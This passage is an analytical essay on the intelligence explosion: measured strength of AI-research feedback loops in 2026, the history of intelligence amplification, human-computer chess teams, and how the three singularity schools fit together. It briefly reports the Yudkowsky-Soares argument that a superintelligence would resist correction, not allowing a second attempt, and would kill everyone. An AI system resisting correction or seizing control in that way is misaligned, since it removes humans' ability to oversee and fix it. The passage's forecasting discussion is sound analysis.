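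Another difficulty is that many past improvements in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 study Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that basic training methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. As an extreme example, suppose capability equals computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but algorithms stop helping once their quality exceeds the computing power. With 100 units of computing power, raising the quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 10,000 adds nothing unless computing power also increases.

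The pattern could also have arisen because developers expected more chips every year and looked for algorithms to suit them. If chips stopped arriving, they might look for different kinds of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could find out more by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

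### One runaway or a growing economy

Even if r is above 1, one machine will not necessarily leave the rest of the world behind. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", which he called "FOOM". *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes him as saying that "fast" meant weeks or hours, and that the resulting system would soon deliver technology that would take humans decades to develop.

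Yudkowsky argued that human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in relatively few ways, yet only humans went to the moon. A few good insights into the design of minds might therefore make an enormous difference. An AI could apply them to its own code at once, without hiring or trading with anyone. Its rivals would have trouble copying the improvements if their systems worked differently.

Hanson thought intelligence depended more on many small insights, including knowledge of particular subjects, than on a few deep ones. Any one project produces only a tiny share of these insights, so it gets most of what it needs from others. When farming and industry sped up growth, no one farm or factory took over the world. Hanson expected AI to speed up growth even more, but through an economy of many competing firms that bought, copied and sold improvements.

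AI's development since then gives each of them some support. The most advanced systems need vast amounts of data and computing power, which companies pay for with investors' money and customers' fees. This is closer to Hanson's view. But a few companies do much of the research that improves these systems, and they can use a new model themselves before anyone else sees it.

Davidson and colleagues split the feedback into three loops, which makes it easier to see when each of the two might be right. They measure progress in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

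| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a model | About 50% | $10^{13}$ times |
| Chip technology | The design of chips | Many months to produce enough new chips | About 65% | A further $10^6$ times |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | A further $10^5$ times, or $10^{14}$ with solar power from space |

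The loops probably begin in this order and then run together. Davidson and colleagues give a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would accelerate, and a 90% chance that all three together would. Their estimates leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. They give chip production the highest probability of any single loop because robots that can build everything, including more robots, double their output when their number doubles. Any improvement in the robots then raises r above 1, provided raw materials don't run short.

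The fastest loop is therefore also the least likely to sustain itself. A software explosion would resemble Yudkowsky's prediction, because it could happen inside one company with the chips it already had. An explosion that needed new factories would be much more like Hanson's, because it would involve mines, power stations and suppliers in many countries. Davidson and colleagues expect this second kind to spread power more widely because it would involve all of them.

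The delays also affect the shape of the growth. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that recent economic models make growth to infinity look easier than it is. Ord's analysis centers on the *generation time*, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. If it never falls below three months, at most four generations fit into a year, so capability cannot become infinite in that time. It could still rise from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, which is faster than exponential growth. Growth to infinity would require the generations to become shorter without limit.

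### Calculating the strength of the loop in 2026

By 2026, AI was doing enough of the work at AI companies for researchers to look for the feedback loop in practice, though they sometimes meant different things by it. Two of Cunningham's group pointed out in a note for METR (2026) that some people say "recursive self-improvement" whenever AI contributes to better AI, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without any human help.

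Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term. They ask whether there is *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that progress in AI would keep speeding up even if nobody added any more people, chips or other outside resources. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the returns to research, which they estimate at about 1, because algorithms and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year;
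- the extra research that results from a more capable AI;
- the extra capability that results from better algorithms, which they estimate from Epoch's Capabilities Index.

On that index, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With returns of 1, progress will fade unless those 4.5 points double the amount of effective research, which is about 15% more research for each point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated companies' actual gains by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, AI was not clearly making engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if they were right, the gain would be only 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold rise in productivity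 over those 16 points.

The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. But the answer is very sensitive to its assumptions. In the following table, which applies the paper's formula to other plausible inputs, progress accelerates by itself if the strength of the loop is above 1:

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Productivity rose fourfold and algorithms improve threefold a year, as in the paper | 0.56 |
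| Productivity only doubled | 0.28 |
| The whole fourfold rise came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, a recent estimate by Anson Ho | 1.18 |

According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high and writing code is only part of research, both of which make the loop weaker. But the paper also says that each point has recently been worth more than before, which makes the loop stronger, and that an average over the whole period hides this. In their note for METR, the two economists call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

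In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, published in September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam reached a lower estimate. He calculated that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2. Much of the gap between this and 0.56 may depend on which reports of productivity one believes. Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which gives a strength of 0.14 to 0.28 under Cunningham's formula.

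### How much of the research AI does

The companies' own figures for the use of coding agents rose quickly during 2026. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research computing used by coding agents inside the company had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Both figures show that researchers found the agents worth using, but they measure research inputs and cannot show how much faster the research went.

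Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, objects that the company has shown only faster coding, entirely under human control. That is a fair criticism of the line count, since a program can be longer without being better. It applies less well to another Anthropic test, which compared researchers' and Claude's choices about what to do next in AI research. An early Mythos model made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

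AI has performed less well in tests where it works alone. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, describes four attempts at autonomous research and reports weaknesses in both execution and taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Developers report that their models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but seldom succeed at complex debugging.

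METR also tried a task with a much clearer score, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models an already highly optimized version and up to $10,000 each, and the models made only small contributions. METR estimates that a person needs roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each further 1% improvement, but considers this estimate very uncertain.

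Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare today's AI agents to apple-picking robots that can reach only the lower branches. The first robot saves a great deal of work, but a hundred more of the same height save very little because they reach the same apples. On this view, more copies of today's AI would soon run out of useful research to do, and acceleration would depend on how quickly new models became able to do harder research.

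The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI systems may be able to solve harder problems quite soon. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his comparison with mathematics, where AI took about three years to go from failing at four-digit addition to solving a famous open problem. Patel argues that AI research resembles this kind of mathematics because persistence uncovers many results that people have overlooked. The main difference is that a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment.

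Forecasters disagree about as widely as the models do. In his newsletter *Import AI* in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without help. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports the prediction and quotes him as expecting the trend, if anything, to speed up further. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the pace of growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts agreed with the much weaker statement that automating AI research *could* lead to an intelligence explosion.

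### A doubled pace at Anthropic

Naam argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. That autumn, Anthropic gave METR's staff extensive access to its internal data. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, quotes METR's finding that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. A few days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI.

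This is the strongest evidence so far that the loop has begun to matter, but outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic removed a lot of data from the public version and METR relied on the company's own capability index. The result is also limited to well-specified tasks, where Cunningham and colleagues expected a narrow acceleration to appear first.

Seb Krier of Google DeepMind objected that Anthropic's spending on computing power had been growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which answers part of the objection. But companies also use computing power for experiments and for running their AI researchers, as OpenAI's hundredfold increase shows.

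A doubled pace is also compatible with an r on either side of 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number", which works much like Yudkowsky's k, to compare the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. In its model, AI can progress rapidly while this number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration. If Anthropic's researchers doubled their productivity once and stayed at that level, progress would jump to a higher speed and then slow down unless the company kept adding chips and people. If the loop were sustaining itself, the next doubling would take less additional outside help, or none.

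## Amplifying human intelligence instead of building machine intelligence

The doubled pace at Anthropic can be described both as AI systems helping to build better AI systems and as engineers getting more done because they had better tools. The second description belongs to a separate tradition called intelligence amplification, or IA. Some writers use that term for the whole feedback loop, whether humans or machines become smarter. Vinge used it more narrowly for raising the effective intelligence of humans, and he contrasted it with AI.

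### From Ashby's amplifier to Engelbart's workstation

The wider usage appears as early as *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956). W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, wanted ordinary people to be able to solve problems beyond any human mind. He noted that intelligence tests had found very few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200, so looking for a genius would not help much. He thought breeding one was equally misguided. The Romans may have considered breeding stronger slaves, but the real advance in physical power came from the steam engine. A modern workman controls a thousand horsepower, although his muscles supply only about a tenth of one. Ashby wrote that an amplifier of the same ratio would give a thinker an IQ of a million. The figure means little, since IQ only ranks people against one another, but the comparison explains his aim.

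Ashby thought that intelligence consisted of selection. A random process will eventually produce every answer, and the ability to reject the wrong ones distinguishes a genius. He argued that a small selection can set off a much larger one. Someone who needs a plumber chooses between the two he knows, a choice of one bit. His secretary then picks that plumber's number from 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. Ashby's textbook of the same year, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, applies this to machines. If it takes 1,000 bits of selection to make a thermostat, and the thermostat then makes 36,500 one-bit corrections in a year, its maker has amplified his selection about 36 times. In the same way, a designer could build a regulator more capable than himself.

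This works only if the machine can search efficiently. The textbook gives the example of looking for one particular atom among the roughly $10^{73}$ in the visible universe. Checking a million atoms a second would take far too long, but halving the possibilities once a second would take just over four minutes. But the searcher must be able to tell which half contains the atom, and such a test is rarely available for hard problems.

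Ashby's amplifier does the thinking itself, so most people today would call it AI. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* uses the term in his sense and gives the example of a chess program that eventually makes better decisions than its programmer.

In 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that people should set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the searching, calculating and plotting.

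Licklider's own figure implies a bottleneck like the one Thorstad describes, with the person as the slowest step. Even if a computer did the 85% instantly, he would work only 6.7 times as fast. He also did not expect the partnership to last forever, conceding that machines would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. He cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. He estimated that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

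Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later helped invent the computer mouse, added the idea of a feedback loop. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) describes a trained person and that person's tools, language and methods as a single system to be improved. Engelbart thought native intelligence seldom limited what people achieved, and that any one improvement would lead to a chain of others. He therefore recommended that researchers pursue the quickest gains first, starting with computer programming, and use their increased effectiveness to pursue the next ones.

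This is the loop of the intelligence explosion with people as part of it, and Engelbart described it three years before Good's best-known paper. But his ambitions were more modest than an explosion. He hoped for enormous gains, comparable to those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing ships. A jet is perhaps fifty times as fast as a horse.

### Vinge's hopes and doubts

Apart from AI, all of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence involve people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely a much easier route than AI, because the hardest development problems had already been solved in humans. He also thought IA was already happening, mostly unrecognized. For example, he said someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He believed computer systems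 would collapse under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, the discussion network where administrators helped one another.

Vinge suggested projects that would speed up the amplification of human intelligence. Researchers could design software to make a committee work as a "combination organism", or decision aids that users can guide as well as follow. They could also connect computers to the nervous system. He thought that even a connection of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a link to the optic nerve might carry a million. Adding a new high-bandwidth channel to those the brain already has would be far harder, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the connection.

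Yudkowsky has doubted that IA is easier. He once compared upgrading a brain to inflating a bird to the size of a jumbo jet and expecting it to fly. Evolution solved many problems in building the brain, but the resulting design is hard for engineers to extend. Tools outside the skull avoid this difficulty, which may be why they have progressed much faster than implants.

Vinge had hoped that IA would also be safer, but he ended up unsure. In his conference paper, he credits an informal reviewer with the remark that IA for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge (1993) makes the point himself in *Technological Singularity*, his revision of the text for the *Whole Earth Review*. He wrote that humans have evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human.

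### How long one cycle takes

In his 2007 summary of the three schools, Yudkowsky uses human enhancement to explain the feedback loop. He writes that people with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their greater intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. This example illustrates his core claim well. It fits his strong claim less well, because that claim involves progress moving to the timescale of transistors, while a person with an implant still does much of her thinking with neurons.

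Kurzweil avoids this problem by letting the machine part take over. In a 2001 essay, he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent as today's and thinking a thousand times as fast in "primarily nonbiological brains". They would invent ways to become still more intelligent, until they made a century of progress in an hour. In his 2024 book, he expects tiny robots to connect the brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. If such a hybrid started out half biological and its machine part doubled in power every year, the biological part would contribute about a thousandth of the total after ten years. Kurzweil still calls the result human because it grew out of human civilization. That origin matters a great deal for what the hybrid might care about, but in terms of speed, the hybrid is almost the same as AI.

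Whether enhancement can drive an intelligence explosion depends on how long each cycle of enhancement takes and what it improves. The next table assumes that every cycle makes researchers 10% more productive, so their productivity doubles after a little over seven cycles. The three-month cycle for machine minds is Davidson and colleagues' estimate of how long it takes to train a model, and the other cycle lengths are rough guesses.

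| Route | One cycle | What improves | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic selection | 25 years | The brains of one generation of children | 180 years |
| Brain interfaces | 5 years | The link between brain and computer | 36 years |
| Software tools | 1 month | Everything except the brain | 7 months |
| Machine minds | 3 months | The mind itself, in every copy | 22 months |

Genetic selection is slow because children have to grow up before they can do research. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11.5 IQ points if geneticists could predict the inherited part of intelligence far better than they can now. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues put the gain at about 2.5 points, using the genetic data then available. Laboratories might eventually produce eggs and sperm from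 embryonic cells and breed several generations in a dish, a technique whose main steps work in mice. This would increase the gain in each human generation, but the children would still need more than twenty years to become researchers.

Interfaces can improve faster, though most progress so far has restored lost abilities. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that an implant let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly communicate at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. It is unclear how much a healthy person would gain from a faster connection, because many people can already read faster than they can think through what they read.

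In the table, software tools look the most explosive, but they have the lowest ceiling. If tools could do only Licklider's 85%, productivity would double fewer than three times before the remaining human work limited it. To go further, the tools would have to take over that work too, and the process would no longer be IA in Vinge's sense. Human enhancement does create a feedback loop, as Engelbart saw, but the loop is either slow or eventually limited by the human in it.

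### What happened to human-computer chess teams

Vinge proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, which he thought might do as much for intelligence amplification as computer entrants had done for AI. Garry Kasparov tried such a pairing in León in 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue. He and Veselin Topalov each played with a computer at hand. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games, but the assisted match ended 3–3. Kasparov explained that he had lost his advantage in calculating tactics because the computers did the calculating for both players.

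In 2005, the website Playchess held a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Grandmasters with computers took part, but two American amateurs using three ordinary computers at once won. They were skilled at deciding what the programs should examine and what to do when the programs disagreed. Kasparov concluded in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that a weak player with a good process could beat a strong player with a worse one. This fits Engelbart's approach, which included methods and training in the system to be improved.

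The human advantage shrank as the programs got better. The best evidence now comes from correspondence chess, whose international federation lets players consult programs for days before each move. At the highest level, nearly every game ends in a draw. A person may still help choose openings or steer towards positions that programs evaluate poorly, but these skills rarely win games against an opponent with similar software. The period in which a person could substantially improve the play of the strongest chess programs therefore seems to have lasted between ten and twenty years. Licklider had guessed that the partnership between people and computers in general would last fifteen.

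People may remain useful partners to computers for longer in other kinds of work than in chess. Chess has a ceiling, since probably neither side can win if neither makes a serious mistake, and this is partly why draws are so common. Research has no such ceiling in sight. The rules of chess also define winning, whereas in Licklider's partnership people chose the goals and criteria. But he also left people to form the hypotheses, which takes much the same skill as judging which chess moves deserve attention, and chess programs no longer depend on people for that.

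### What AI does for programmers

Programming is a more direct test because Engelbart targeted it first and better programmers can build better tools. The results depend heavily on what researchers measure.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The result is weak evidence about beginners or newer systems, because these developers knew their code unusually well and mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

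METR started a larger follow-up later that year. Developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the range ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, also with a range that included no effect. However, some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and many participants held back tasks they would have hated to do unaided, which were probably the tasks where AI helped most. METR therefore thought the true benefit was likely to be larger than it had measured, and decided to change the experiment's design.

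He et al. (2026) measured output instead, and in a study of 802 developers found 2.09 times the baseline number of code submissions. METR's result of 18% less time per task would raise output by only about 22%, but both figures can be right. Someone who runs several AI agents at once may finish many more tasks in a day even if each one takes as long as before. Developers may also split their work into smaller submissions or take on jobs that were previously not worth the trouble. A count of submissions cannot distinguish these cases or measure how useful the code was.

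The mistake METR's first group made may matter more for the feedback loop than either speed. The group thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and their estimate was off by about 40 percentage points. Calculations of the loop's strength that rely on surveys, including the one in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, could contain similar errors. The newer tools are much better, so the engineers may well be right that they gained, but finding out how much requires an experiment or a measure of finished research.

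### Should people enhance themselves first?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want governments to stop its development worldwide, and they favour making humans more intelligent in the meantime. They reason that engineers would have to give a superintelligence the right goals on the first real attempt, because it would not allow a second. People are bad at this kind of problem and often believe in plans that then fail. Much smarter people might be able to recognize, before trying a plan, that it would fail.

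A few hundred exceptional researchers might be enough, so the argument does not require an explosion of human intelligence. A slow improvement loop is a disadvantage for anyone who wants rapid progress, but it is an advantage here because society would have decades to notice if something went wrong. An enhanced human would also start with human feelings and a human upbringing, while nobody knows how to give a machine reliable motives.

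The halt on AI development would have to last until enhancement produced results. Children selected as embryos today would start their careers in the late 2040s. Treatments for adults could work sooner, if anyone can develop them, but many of the genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is growing. If Vinge was right about competition, no ban would last that long. Supporters of a halt can answer that countries have shown restraint with some other weapons, and that they would need a long halt even without an enhancement programme.

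Greater intelligence might also fail to bring better judgement. Von Neumann, a common example of what enhanced humans could be like, reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Enhanced researchers could decide to build a superintelligence themselves, and would be better at it than anyone now alive. They might also form Vinge's sinister elite, particularly if only the rich could afford enhancement. As Vinge suggests, a machine built from scratch could be kinder than such people, but somebody would first have to know how to build a kind one, which is the problem Yudkowsky and Soares want the enhanced humans to solve.

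The most practical difficulty is that the two approaches are hard to separate. Vinge expected advances in AI to have applications in intelligence amplification, and vice versa, and the coding agents of 2026 support his prediction. They are the most widely used tools for amplifying programmers' abilities, and the companies trying to build superintelligence both make them and use them to build their next models. Governments that enforced a halt would have to decide which of these tools people could keep.

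## Where the three schools support and contradict each other

The coding agents of 2026 also make the three schools harder to separate. Their rising test scores are evidence of accelerating change, and their work on new models is a feedback loop, though so far a weak one. Their developers cannot predict in any detail what much more capable successors would do. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that the schools' core claims all support each other and that only the strong claims tend to conflict.

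He was right that the core claims support each other, if "support" means that evidence for one makes the others more likely. The core unpredictability claim includes the prediction that technology will *shortly* improve on human intelligence, which is easier to believe if technology is speeding up. Faster progress would also let minds start improving minds sooner. The resulting loop could keep change accelerating after companies had run out of engineers to hire, and minds far beyond ours would probably make the future different in kind.

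How much the acceleration of technology supports the idea that smarter minds can make still smarter ones depends on what caused the acceleration. In Kremer's model, technology sped up because more people were alive to have ideas. If that is the whole explanation, the acceleration should end when population growth does, and it is no evidence for the idea.

### Dating an event without seeing past it

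Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends today's version of Moore's law to 2099, long after machines become smarter than people. This contradicts the strong unpredictability thesis, because the forecaster is trying to outguess those machines.

Yudkowsky's strong version of accelerating change is about when technologies, including artificial intelligence, will arrive. The strong unpredictability thesis covers only the time after artificial intelligence arrives, so the two are compatible. But they conflict if one also assumes that the curves continue past that point, as Kurzweil does in his forecasts for 2049, 2059 and 2099.

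He could defend some of them with the chess argument, in which a weak player foresees the result of a game but not the moves. More computing power would help with almost any goal, so we might expect superhuman minds to keep increasing it even if we can't predict what they would compute. This is compatible with Vinge's milder claim that the future would become less knowable, but not with the claim that it would be "absolutely unpredictable". It also gives no reason to expect the specific amount of computing power that the old curve gives for 2099.

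### The old trend and the new researchers

Yudkowsky thought the same forecast also contradicted the strong version of the intelligence explosion, because it was too slow. Suppose that computing power doubles every two years and that machines take over the research in 2039. If the old trend continues, computing power doubles thirty more times by 2099, a billionfold increase. But if the researchers run on the computers they improve, and each doubling takes half as long as the last, those thirty doublings take four years, and computing power reaches the level forecast for 2099 in 2043. Slow factories would delay this, but the original forecast would be right only if the delay were 56 years.

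This conflict also depends on the added assumption that growth after 2039 follows the same pattern as growth before it. An explosion can follow a smooth curve. Solomonoff's equations describe one that does, and anybody who trusted them could calculate its date and believe in both smooth curves and an explosion without contradiction. Yudkowsky wrote that an explosion need not be smooth, but he did not rule out a smooth one.

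The exact point where Kurzweil's own model parts from the explosion is a single equation in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. In that model, computing power $V$ is proportional to knowledge $W$, so $V = c_1W$, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by the resources $N$ that society devotes to it. Kurzweil lets $N$ grow exponentially on its own. If $N$ grows with knowledge instead, so that $N = c_3W$, then

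$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_2NV = c_1c_2c_3W^2$$

$$W = \frac{W_0}{1 - c_1c_2c_3W_0\,t}$$

and knowledge becomes infinite at $t = 1/(c_1c_2c_3W_0)$. Everything else in the model is the same.

Sandberg, who pointed this out, saw no clear reason why $N$ should be independent of $W$, since knowledge could make the economy that supplies the resources grow faster. He added that *any* positive feedback from knowledge to resources would produce a finite-time singularity. This is slightly too strong, because another example in his review shows that if resources grew only with the logarithm of knowledge, the result would be a double exponential rather than a singularity.

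However, quite weak feedback is enough. The next table starts with knowledge growing at 10% a year. In the middle column, resources grow by 1% a year regardless of knowledge. In the last column, resources also start out growing by 1% a year, but they are proportional to $W^{0.1}$, so knowledge has to grow about a thousandfold before they double.

| Years | Knowledge if resources grow on their own | Knowledge if resources grow with knowledge |
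|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 33 | 35 |
| 50 | 660 | 1,020 |
| 70 | 25,000 | 169,000 |
| 90 | 2.2 million | 10 billion |
| 100 | 29 million | infinite |

No historical record would be precise enough to tell the two apart over the first thirty years, so a good fit to the past cannot show whether Kurzweil was right to keep $N$ separate.

There is some evidence that he was not. According to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Better AI seems to bring in money for more research. But revenue and capability have both risen over time, so the pattern doesn't prove that one caused the other. The group also lists other things that affect revenue, such as the share of computing power used to serve customers.

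For most of the history of computing, a company with ten times the budget could not find ten times as many good engineers. If AI systems do the research, $N$ includes those systems, and better software lets the same chips run more of them. The case for making $N$ depend on $W$ is therefore much stronger after research is automated than before.

Kurzweil's model also leaves out the growing difficulty of research. If progress slows in proportion to $W^h$, the exponent in the equation above falls from 2 to $2-h$, and knowledge still becomes infinite if $h$ is below 1. Since $h = 1/r$, this is the same as requiring the returns to research, $r$, to be above 1.

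### A prediction about minds beyond prediction

The strong versions of the remaining pair, the unpredictability thesis and the intelligence explosion, contradict each other without any added assumption. Anyone who expects smarter-than-human minds to keep improving until they become superintelligent is predicting what happens after such minds appear. If that period is absolutely unpredictable, the prediction is unjustified. The minds might lose interest in improving themselves, as the machine does in the story that Good discussed.

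The contradiction depends on the word "absolutely". If we replace it with Vinge's "less knowable", an intelligence explosion becomes one of the best reasons to accept the unpredictability thesis, because it would leave little time between minds we can partly understand and minds we can't understand at all.

Robin Hanson has predicted much more about a world with machine minds. In a 1998 model that Sandberg reviews, machines first make human workers more valuable and then, as computers get cheaper, begin to replace them. The economy then grows at least ten times as fast as it does now, even if technology does not speed up. Human wages fall along with the price of computers, and machine minds multiply so fast that each has less and less to live on. People could still get richer if they kept their share of the capital. These forecasts rely on competition and prices, so they do not require guessing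 what a superhuman mind is thinking. They could all be wrong, but a believer in absolute unpredictability has to reject them without looking at the economics.

### What the founders combined

Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil kept to one school. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge used Kurzweil's method, basing his date largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of hardware progress. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising for thirty years that results would come within the next thirty. To keep his own forecast from slipping in the same way, Vinge gave a fixed range of 2005 to 2030, which has about four years left.

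He also predicted that as the Singularity approached, automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas would spread faster. When he began writing, such ideas took decades to become commonplace. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination. But he thought the Singularity itself might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and he imagined them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". Vinge thus believed that one could predict the event to within a 25-year range and still be surprised when it happened.

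Vinge's paper gives the "essence" of the Singularity twice, first as superhumanity and a few pages later as the "intellectual runaway". Yudkowsky, however, made Vinge the representative of a school defined by a different idea, unpredictability. Sandberg reads Vinge's passage on machines that run simulations faster than people as a restatement of Good's intelligence explosion.

Kurzweil's curve leads him to predict an intelligence explosion, which his equations do not model. The enhanced scientists in his 2001 essay redesign their own minds until they make a century of progress in an hour, about 880,000 times the pace of 2000. At his estimated rate of one doubling every ten years, the pace would not get that high until almost 2200. Yet he expects machine intelligence to be billions of times as powerful as biological intelligence before the middle of this century. These scientists use their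 own discoveries to speed up their work, which is what happens when $N$ depends on $W$.

### Each thesis without the others

Although the founders combined the theses, each can be true when the other two are false. *What I think of the three kinds of technological singularity*, a 2009 blog post, defends only accelerating change. The post says technologies plausibly advance one another, as electronics and the theory of computation did, but questions whether raw intelligence is the main driver of progress. Einstein could develop relativity largely by thinking, but Darwin needed years of observation and Faraday had to tinker with equipment. On this view, brain research will improve through better scanners and surgery, and a smarter mind would still have to wait for the experiments. The post also finds no reason why such a mind must be unpredictable, and notes that people already fail to foresee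 the effects of ordinary inventions.

The unpredictability thesis could be true without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If humans range from 85 to 115 on some scale and a machine starts at zero and gains five points a year, it stays below the human range for 17 years, then passes through it in six. People who notice only differences near their own level would see a sudden leap. Vinge's answer to whether computers would ever be as smart as humans was "Yes, but only briefly", and that would be true in this model even though progress never speeds up. If the machines also did not improve one another, there would be no intelligence explosion, but minds smarter than ours could still shape a future we could not foresee.

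Forecasting can fail even without superhuman minds. Kay Hamacher, whose work Sandberg also reviews, used a simple market model in which this year's price determines how much producers supply next year, which in turn determines next year's price. With some supply and demand curves, prices become chaotic, and small errors in the starting figures grow exponentially. If the errors double every year, measuring the market a thousand times as accurately extends the forecast by only ten years. This fits the broad sense of "prediction horizon" in Sandberg's list but not Vinge's thesis, in which forecasting fails because of superior minds.

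An intelligence explosion does not need accelerating change either, because Good's argument does not rely on a historical trend. Technology could slow down for fifty years because discoveries keep getting harder, and somebody could then write a program slightly better than people at improving programs. If each improvement led to more than one other of the same size, an explosion would begin despite the stagnation. Its result could also be fairly predictable if the programmers had managed to give the machine a goal they understood.

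### *AI 2027*, a forecast in three parts

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, combines all three theses. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. In the scenario, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes it, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially. The resulting intelligence explosion passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

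*AI 2027* forecasts 2025 and 2026 mostly by extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test results. From 2027, it adjusts those trends upward to account for AI's contribution to research, and warns that the effects of this contribution are much harder to predict. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the companies race ahead and one in which they slow down. Each school's thesis applies to a different period, so the scenario avoids the contradictions between their strong claims.

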